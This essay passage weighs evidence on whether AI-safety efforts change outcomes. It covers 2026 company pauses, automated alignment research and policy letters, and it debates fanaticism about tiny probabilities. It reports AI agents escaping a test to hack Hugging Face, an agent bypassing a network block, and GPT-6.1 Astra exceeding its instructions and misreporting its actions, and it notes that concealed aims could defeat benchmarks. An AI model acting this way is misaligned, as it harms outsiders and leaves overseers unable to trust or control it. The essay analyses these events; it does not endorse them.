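Most of the guesses behind p are about what people will do, such as whether a company will adopt a safety test or a government will pass a law and keep it. Past attempts to influence AI development are the obvious place to check these guesses, and there were many in 2026. To judge each attempt, we need to know what changed, whether the attempt caused the change, how long the change lasted, and what would have happened otherwise. A company's promise to be careful doesn't raise p if the company drops the promise before having to act on it, or would have been just as careful without it.

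### Research on known faults

Cause and effect are easiest to establish in experiments, because researchers can compare treated and untreated models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults in other AI models, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

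Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and saw its scores on several benchmarks (standard tests). It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The experimenters rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one benchmark from the agents to check that the improvement was real.

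The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, including on the hidden benchmarks, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

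The experiment leaves little doubt about what caused the improvement, but nobody tested whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and it closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released after its ordinary safety training had closed 72%, which is some evidence of what would have happened without the automated method. The method came close to what the company could already do, and its main advantage was cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150.

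Cheaper safety research could considerably raise the probability of success if strong AI fails in measurable ways. But the agents could improve only what a benchmark could score, and a very capable system that concealed its aims might score well on one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger. When AI agents do research that people find hard to check, the results may look convincing but contain errors that neither the people nor the agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system.

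### A dropped pledge and a shelved release

Anthropic promised to stop training any model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, a little over two years later, as the argument from competition predicts. One executive said such commitments made no sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead, Semafor reported. According to CP24 (2026), Anthropic also said that flaws in the old policy could make it harder to compete.

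Nine months later, however, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. Smaller experiments would continue and make up some of the lost time. The promise did not bind Anthropic for long, but the company later slowed down without it.

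OpenAI held back work or releases four times in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's account of the summer and on press reports, including Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

| What happened | What OpenAI held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Some training of its most advanced models | Smaller-scale work resumed after two weeks, and a large training run on 28 August |
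| In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities | The model's release, and internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | Release began on 3 September, with the strongest hacking functions limited to trusted testers |
| On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network block and reached a public chatbot | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Training had resumed by mid-November, without internet access |
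| In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions and misreported its actions | The release planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

The incidents explain much of the timing. Sam Altman had been a leading advocate of fast development, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the July breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. A company whose agents had just hacked an outsider would probably have stopped the work that led to the hack even if nobody had ever campaigned for AI safety.

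Earlier work on safety explains the August delay better. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted because its own evaluations suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level. Someone had to define that level beforehand, and people outside the companies had asked for such rules for years. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal to tie pauses to tests for dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. Still, the breach a few weeks earlier may have made OpenAI more willing to follow its own rule.

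There was also a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI's head of safety systems says that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Few customers want an assistant like that, so a company with no interest in the far future might also have held it back. The delay made users safer only if GPT-6.2 behaves better than GPT-6.1 would have.

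These pauses count against the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI announced its summer pause days after Anthropic insisted that it did not need one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, OpenAI released a model that it said beat Anthropic's strongest on a test of professional work. But a delay of a few weeks is a small setback, and none of these cases shows what a company would do if caution meant a delay of a year.

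### Dividing the credit

Suppose that a company has a 60% chance of pausing after a serious breach, but would have had only a 30% chance if nobody had ever campaigned for pauses. If campaigning never prevents a pause, then half of the pauses that follow such breaches would not have happened without it:

**(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5.**

The 60% might one day be estimated from a record of many breaches, but the 30% cannot be, because every leading AI company has spent years hearing the arguments for caution.

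Credit is also hard to divide among several causes. If OpenAI would have delayed Astra only with both a written threshold and a recent breach, removing either one would remove the delay, so each gets full credit. If two campaigns had each been enough to persuade the company, removing either one would have changed nothing, so each campaign's own p would be zero even though together they persuaded it. A donor therefore can't work out what one more campaign would achieve by dividing a past success among the groups that worked for it.

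### Letters, laws and accords

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

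The letter seems to have caused that change, but it may also have been partly a result of it, because the companies had already begun to shift their position. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter also appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.

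An earlier appeal is roughly comparable to the employees'. In 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. No prohibition followed. The employees had fewer signatures but more access, asked for less, and wrote after a frightening incident. Any of these differences could explain why companies responded more warmly to them.

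The warm response was also an endorsement, which is easy to give. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law and arguing that only a law could make every company comply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposed, which include independent testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors.

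Governments can force a change quickly, but it may not last. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it feared that hostile users could get around their safeguards. Fortune (2026) described the restrictions as short-lived. Officials first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and both models were available again soon afterwards.

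Illinois's 2026 law on audits of AI developers is more likely to last than a voluntary commitment, because a company cannot withdraw from it when a rival catches up. Legislators could still repeal it, or Congress could override it. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that also provides for outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and some signatories had endorsed more caution two weeks earlier, so it may mostly record what they already intended to do.

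An audit can reveal a danger, but somebody still has to act on it. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that a coordinated slowdown is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so they evidently did not expect their own laws to be enough.

The effect of such a slowdown depends partly on China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. On this estimate, delaying releases would shrink the American lead much less than the argument from competition assumes.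 Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink it more.

### The ozone treaty and the Baruch Plan

No one yet knows what strong AI will lead to, but some efforts to control older technologies have had clear results. The best-known success concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC production. They later tightened it to a nearly complete ban, and every member of the United Nations joined.

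The ozone layer is now recovering. In 2009, NASA scientists estimated that two thirds of it would have disappeared by 2065 if nobody had regulated CFCs. The Montreal Protocol probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and chemical companies were already looking for substitutes. But the loss it helped to avoid was so large that preventing even a modest share of it would be a great achievement. The reduction in CFC emissions has also lasted. When scientists found unexplained emissions of a banned CFC in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

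In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin already had a bomb programme when Baruch spoke, so perhaps no version could have succeeded, however skilfully people argued for it.

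AI resembles the atomic bomb in that rival states expect power from it, and the leader would have to give up an advantage without being certain that the others would comply. CFCs gave no country such an advantage. Manufacturers could replace them with other chemicals at a bearable cost, whereas nobody has a safe, equally useful substitute for strong AI. Scientists could measure both the damage and the cheating by sampling the air, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control. Ozone loss was gradual enough for governments to begin with a weak treaty and strengthen it over several years. An AI takeover might not leave that much time.

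AI also differs from the bomb in ways that weaken the comparison. In 1946 one government owned every atomic bomb, but private companies build the most advanced AI and earn money from it. A state can license or tax those companies, which it could never do to a rival's army. AI incidents that fall well short of a catastrophe, like the breach of July 2026, can also serve as warnings and may persuade people whom arguments have not. The failure of the Baruch Plan therefore suggests that an agreement between great powers would be difficult, but it is weak evidence about rules within one country.

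### From decisions to outcomes

The AI cases provide evidence about decisions, while p concerns whether the arrival of strong AI goes well. As in the earlier example of the analyst trying to change a law, p is the increase in the probability of the better decision multiplied by how much that decision would reduce the risk.

Suppose that campaigners raised the probability of a six-week delay in strong AI by 50 percentage points, and that an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. A six-week delay would then lower the risk by about 0.12 points. The campaign's expected reduction in risk, p, would be half that, about 0.06 points, or 1 in 1,700.

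The record gives some support to a substantial figure for the first factor, though not to 50 points in particular, and almost none to any figure for the second. The delays of 2026 affected one company at a time, and delaying a product or a training run need not delay strong AI. If it doesn't, and the company does nothing useful with the extra time, p is zero even if the campaigners clearly caused the delay. The record is reason enough to abandon the belief that leading AI companies never slow down for safety, but it is much weaker evidence that such decisions affect the final outcome.

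The choice of cases can also mislead. If 20 of 1,000 efforts to steer a technology succeed, and historians remember half of the successes and 1% of the failures, they will cover about ten of each. A reader would conclude that such efforts succeed half the time, when the true rate is 2%. The cases from 2026 have the same defect, because newspapers report on letters that chief executives respond to but seldom on letters that get no response.

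Some successes also go unrecorded, such as when an engineer quietly corrects a dangerous fault or an adviser talks a minister out of a reckless project. But forgotten failures are probably far more common. To measure the success rate, someone would have to list efforts when they begin and follow all of them, including the dull ones. For now, even a complete list of efforts to influence AI would show only which decisions people changed.

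## Whether very small probabilities should count in full

Even if everyone knew that an effort had a particular tiny chance of success, some people would refuse to multiply that chance by the stakes. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill test their own argument with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves an expected 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 1 million lives, a thousand times as many as the safe option, so it is better according to expected value theory, which ranks options by expected value alone. But the gamble will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

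Most people feel that saving the thousand is at least permissible. If they are right, expected value may be a good guide to ordinary risks but a bad one when the probability is tiny and the possible benefit is enormous. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail, though they tentatively conclude that their case doesn't fail in this way.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. Expected value theory is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) gives the example of a donor who can spend $2,000 on saving one life for certain or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research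 might one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, funding it has the higher expected value.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept. He then repeats the offer again and again, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

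| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent because you get ten times as many years of life for a tiny extra risk. Yet after 50,000 trades, you have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

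A ranking is transitive if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. If every ticket is better than the one before it, transitivity makes the last ticket better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness". To avoid it, someone must refuse one of the trades however many years the devil adds, since otherwise he could raise his offer and carry on. For that trade, no finite increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability, which they call "timidity". Making the steps smaller does not help, because the devil can make more offers. The only other way to avoid recklessness is to give up transitivity, which they do not favour.

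Timidity requires rejecting some clear improvements. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to adjust it so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is clearly an improvement. A second adjustment raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person might think a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. But then they must reject at least one of the adjustments, although each one multiplies the lives saved by ten in 99% of the cases in which the machine works and saves one fewer life in the rest.

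Fanaticism has its own difficulties. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite, although every actual result is finite. Someone who maximises expected lives would therefore exchange any result of the gamble, however good, for another play. They would have to rank the gamble above every result it could have, which seems incoherent. Beckstead and Thomas show that other fanatical theories have the same problem, even those that don't use expected values. The only way to avoid it is to reject the principle that if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

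### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. He first questions the intuition against it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people intuitively treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions about a one in a trillion chance are unreliable.

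Wilkinson then presents a dilemma. Suppose you hold that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. You might still think that a large enough prize at those odds is better than saving one life for certain. But if we multiply both payoffs by 1,000, the sure option saves 1,000 lives, so by your own rule the gamble is no longer better. Your ranking has changed only because the payoffs are larger, which is hard to justify if every life has the same value.

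You could instead hold that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a sure benefit, even curing one headache. But if the probability rises from one in a trillion to certainty in tiny steps, there must be a step where saving lives at the lower probability, however many, is no better than curing one headache at the higher one. Otherwise a sequence like the devil's would lead back to fanaticism. The steps can be as small as you like, so your decision could depend on a difference in probability too small for anyone to measure.

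Wilkinson's other main argument adapts an old objection from population ethics. How well people lived in ancient Egypt should not affect which of two charities you support today, since neither can change it. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let such facts affect their choices. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against later criticism.

Critics of fanaticism have a powerful reply based on infinite payoffs. If a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to any sure number of years, they must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that, given a few weak assumptions, a fanatic will sacrifice any finite good for any chance of an infinite one. Such a person would have to judge an AI project mainly by whether it made an infinite payoff more likely, and saving 8 billion people would count for almost nothing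 by comparison. Wilkinson accepts this kind of result in his positronium example, but many people will think it a good reason to reject one of his premises.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) offers another response. It argues that people can set such theories aside without being irrational when enormous values lead to paradox. That would allow someone to save the thousand lives and stop worrying about the devil's tickets. But a donor considering AI work would still need to know whether a p of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ is among the cases where the theories can be set aside.

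### Three ways to limit long shots

Greaves and MacAskill's p of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of AI work can be used to test the alternatives to expected value theory. If the effect is proportional to spending, $1 million buys a p of 10⁻⁸ and $10,000 buys 10⁻¹⁰. These three sums would save 250,000, 250 and 2.5 lives if spent on bed nets. Under expected value theory, the budget doesn't affect which option is better, because at all three levels the two are equal if success would save 25 billion lives.

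In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. More recently, the philosopher Nicholas Smith has argued for this on the grounds that people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision. He concludes that a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability must also tolerate a small margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the threshold for any gamble with finitely many outcomes is below the probability of its least likely outcome, so this version does not rule out fanaticism.

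The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy only over many repetitions. A person lives only once, and too briefly to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson finds this plausible for self-interested choices, but less so for moral ones, because the state of the world depends on the decisions of many people.

A threshold also requires a definition of what counts as one outcome. Someone offered a 50% chance of ten more happy years could describe that as one likely outcome or as countless exact ways the ten years could unfold, each extremely unlikely. On the second description, ignoring every outcome below the threshold would mean ignoring the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the range of results, except to break ties. But saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below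 the threshold is still no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that someone who discounts small probabilities can still be a longtermist. The discount could apply to the probability of catastrophe, of a vast future, or of making a difference. Most published estimates of AI risk are far above a discounting threshold of one in a million. That threshold would exclude the one-in-a-billion credence in settling the solar system that can support Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of future lives. But on their restricted estimate, which assumes humanity lasts a million years on Earth, $1 billion of AI work would still do 4,000 times as much good as the same money spent on bed nets.

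That defence of the $1 billion programme is less secure if the threshold applies to the joint probability that the effort succeeds and the long future follows. Someone who gives the million-year future a 10% chance would put that probability at one in a million, exactly at the threshold. If the threshold applies to p alone, the programme's 10⁻⁵ counts in full, but 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ count as zero. Lowering the threshold to one in a billion would make 10⁻⁸ count in full, and the rule itself doesn't determine which threshold is right.

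**Bounded utility** sets a ceiling on how much good outcomes can add, as in the earlier common-sense utopia argument, so it lowers V instead of p. If the ceiling equals the value of a trillion lives, a gift with a p of 10⁻⁵ is worth at most 10 million lives, one with 10⁻⁸ at most 10,000, and one with 10⁻¹⁰ at most 100. Each figure is 40 times what the same money would achieve through nets. A ceiling therefore blocks arguments that rely on unlimited stakes, but it treats small and large gifts alike.

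The main difficulty with a ceiling on value, as in Beckstead's asteroid story, is that the value of helping people depends on how many good lives exist elsewhere. A ceiling can also produce strange choices when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring a person's life very close to the ceiling, and the person can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the extra second could make the second toss worse.

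Maximizing bounded utility can even mean choosing a long shot. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, people live in a utopia whose history seems equally good, but there is a remote chance that the past was terrible and an earlier generation faked the records. One policy would help everyone alive if the records are true, and another would help only a few people if they are false. The second policy might be better, because a world with a terrible past has much more room for improvement.

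**Aversion to making no difference.** Some donors want to be reasonably confident that their own gift will achieve something. One way to represent this is to give a probability p of making a difference a weight smaller than p, such as p². Probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ then get weights of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰. The next table applies all these rules to an effort that would save 10¹⁸ lives if it succeeded. For simplicity, it treats that number as known and the lives saved by nets as certain.

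| Rule | $1 billion, p = 10⁻⁵ | $1 million, p = 10⁻⁸ | $10,000, p = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 trillion lives | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Ignore p below one in a million | 10 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling worth a trillion lives | 10 million at most | 10,000 at most | 100 at most |
| Weight of p² | 100 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| **Bed nets** | **250,000** | **250** | **2.5** |

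With this weighting, AI work is better than nets for a gift of $1 billion but worse for gifts of $1 million and $10,000. The rule is still fanatical, because a large enough payoff can outweigh even the squared probability. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, the $10,000 gift would be worth 10,000 lives.

The main objection is that caring about the difference you make yourself can conflict with caring about the result. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this with a related attitude, dislike of unknown odds. Suppose you will win $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. You can add a bet that pays $100 for black, either on the same draw or on a draw from a second urn that is exactly half black. Betting on the same draw guarantees you $100. But if you consider only the new bet and dislike unknown odds, you will choose the second urn and leave your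 total winnings uncertain.

### Small probabilities and small changes in probability

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a threshold for ignoring small probabilities also has different implications when it applies to final outcomes. Suppose a gift lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99999999%. The chance that the gift makes a difference is only 10⁻¹⁰, but survival and extinction are both realistic possibilities with or without it. Someone who ignores only unlikely outcomes would therefore ignore neither, and the change of 10⁻¹⁰ still counts. The zeros in the table appear only if the threshold applies to the chance that the donor makes a difference.

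Tarsney thinks people should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference their own actions make. On that view, bounded utility and ignoring extremes may not protect against fanaticism in decisions about existential risk, because those decisions usually involve small changes to middling probabilities. The same is true of voting, since each candidate normally has a reasonable chance of winning whether or not one more person votes.

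He also proves that rejecting every fanatical trade of this wider kind means giving up at least one of three plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He doesn't conclude that everyone must be fanatical, but suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept a middle position, on which a person may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a long shot. On that view, a donor deciding between nets and AI work with a p of 10⁻¹⁰ could reasonably choose either.

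### Whose probability counts

Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge of fanaticism partly by comparing the probability of success with everyday risks. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to reduce that risk by wearing a helmet or a seat belt. They conclude that if spending $1 billion gives society a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, that chance is not too small to act on.

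They are less sure about individuals. In a separate example, they suppose that $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and say that a $10,000 gift would lower it by one in ten billion. (Those inputs give one in 100 billion. One in ten billion would be right for a $1 billion programme.) They doubt that people make everyday decisions because of chances that small. The closest case they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, though people may wear seat belts on short trips for other reasons.

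A seat belt also protects the same person on every journey. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime faces about a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying on the road, if the risk per mile stays the same. If wearing a belt cuts that risk by a third, it has a 1 in 3,000 chance of saving their life. A one-off donation to AI work is not repeated in this way.

Political campaigning is a closer comparison. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* estimates that a volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. People argue about whether campaigning is worth the effort, but they don't dismiss it merely because it combines a low probability with a large payoff. The essay's guess is that a talented person who devotes their life to averting a global catastrophe has a chance of success only one or two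 orders of magnitude lower, which would put it between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

The comparison with voting shows that small probabilities can be worth acting on, but it does not support the guess about catastrophes. Past elections and polls provide evidence of how often a few votes decide the winner, while nobody has a comparable record for preventing AI disasters. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would not solve this problem, because an estimate of 1 in 10 million can have better evidence behind it than an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

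The probability of success can also be small simply because the budget is small. Suppose $10,000 of AI work had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive. It would save eight lives in expectation, about three times as many as the same money spent on malaria nets, even without counting future generations. A donor who ignored every probability below one in a million would still refuse to fund the work.

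### When small contributions add up

The essay on elections raises a further objection to thresholds. If a group of 100 people has roughly 100 times one person's chance of success, applying a threshold could lead each member to stay out of a project that the group as a whole should undertake. The same would happen if 100,000 donors each considered giving $10,000 to AI work. Each gift has a p of 10⁻¹⁰, while together they make up the $1 billion programme with a p of 10⁻⁵. With a threshold of one in a million, every donor would refuse, although the group should fund the programme. Giving p a weight of p² leads to the same conflict in the earlier example with 10¹⁸ lives at stake.

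This is a strong reason not to round each person's share down to zero. But even if all 100,000 donors contribute, there is a 99.999% chance that their programme makes no difference. By contrast, if ten million drivers wear seat belts, the belts will almost certainly save thousands of lives. Monton's worry about gambles that never succeed therefore still applies to a single event like the arrival of strong AI, unless people also support many independent projects.

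The argument fails when all the contributions depend on the same unlikely assumption. If Pascal's mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of having magic, ten billion people handing over their wallets does not raise the chance that any of them benefits, because he either has magic or he doesn't. Likewise, if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that some kind of safety research could work on a superintelligence, a million researchers cannot raise their combined chance of success above one in a billion.

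It can also fail because of what other people do. Suppose a project achieves nothing until it has $1 billion, and other donors will certainly give no more than $10 million. A gift of $10,000 then has a p of zero. The same is true if others have already given all the project can use. But if nobody knows whether the total will reach $1 billion, a gift has some chance of completing it, just as one vote might decide an election. That chance may be higher or lower than an equal share of the group's p, so the donor has to estimate it from what others are likely to give.
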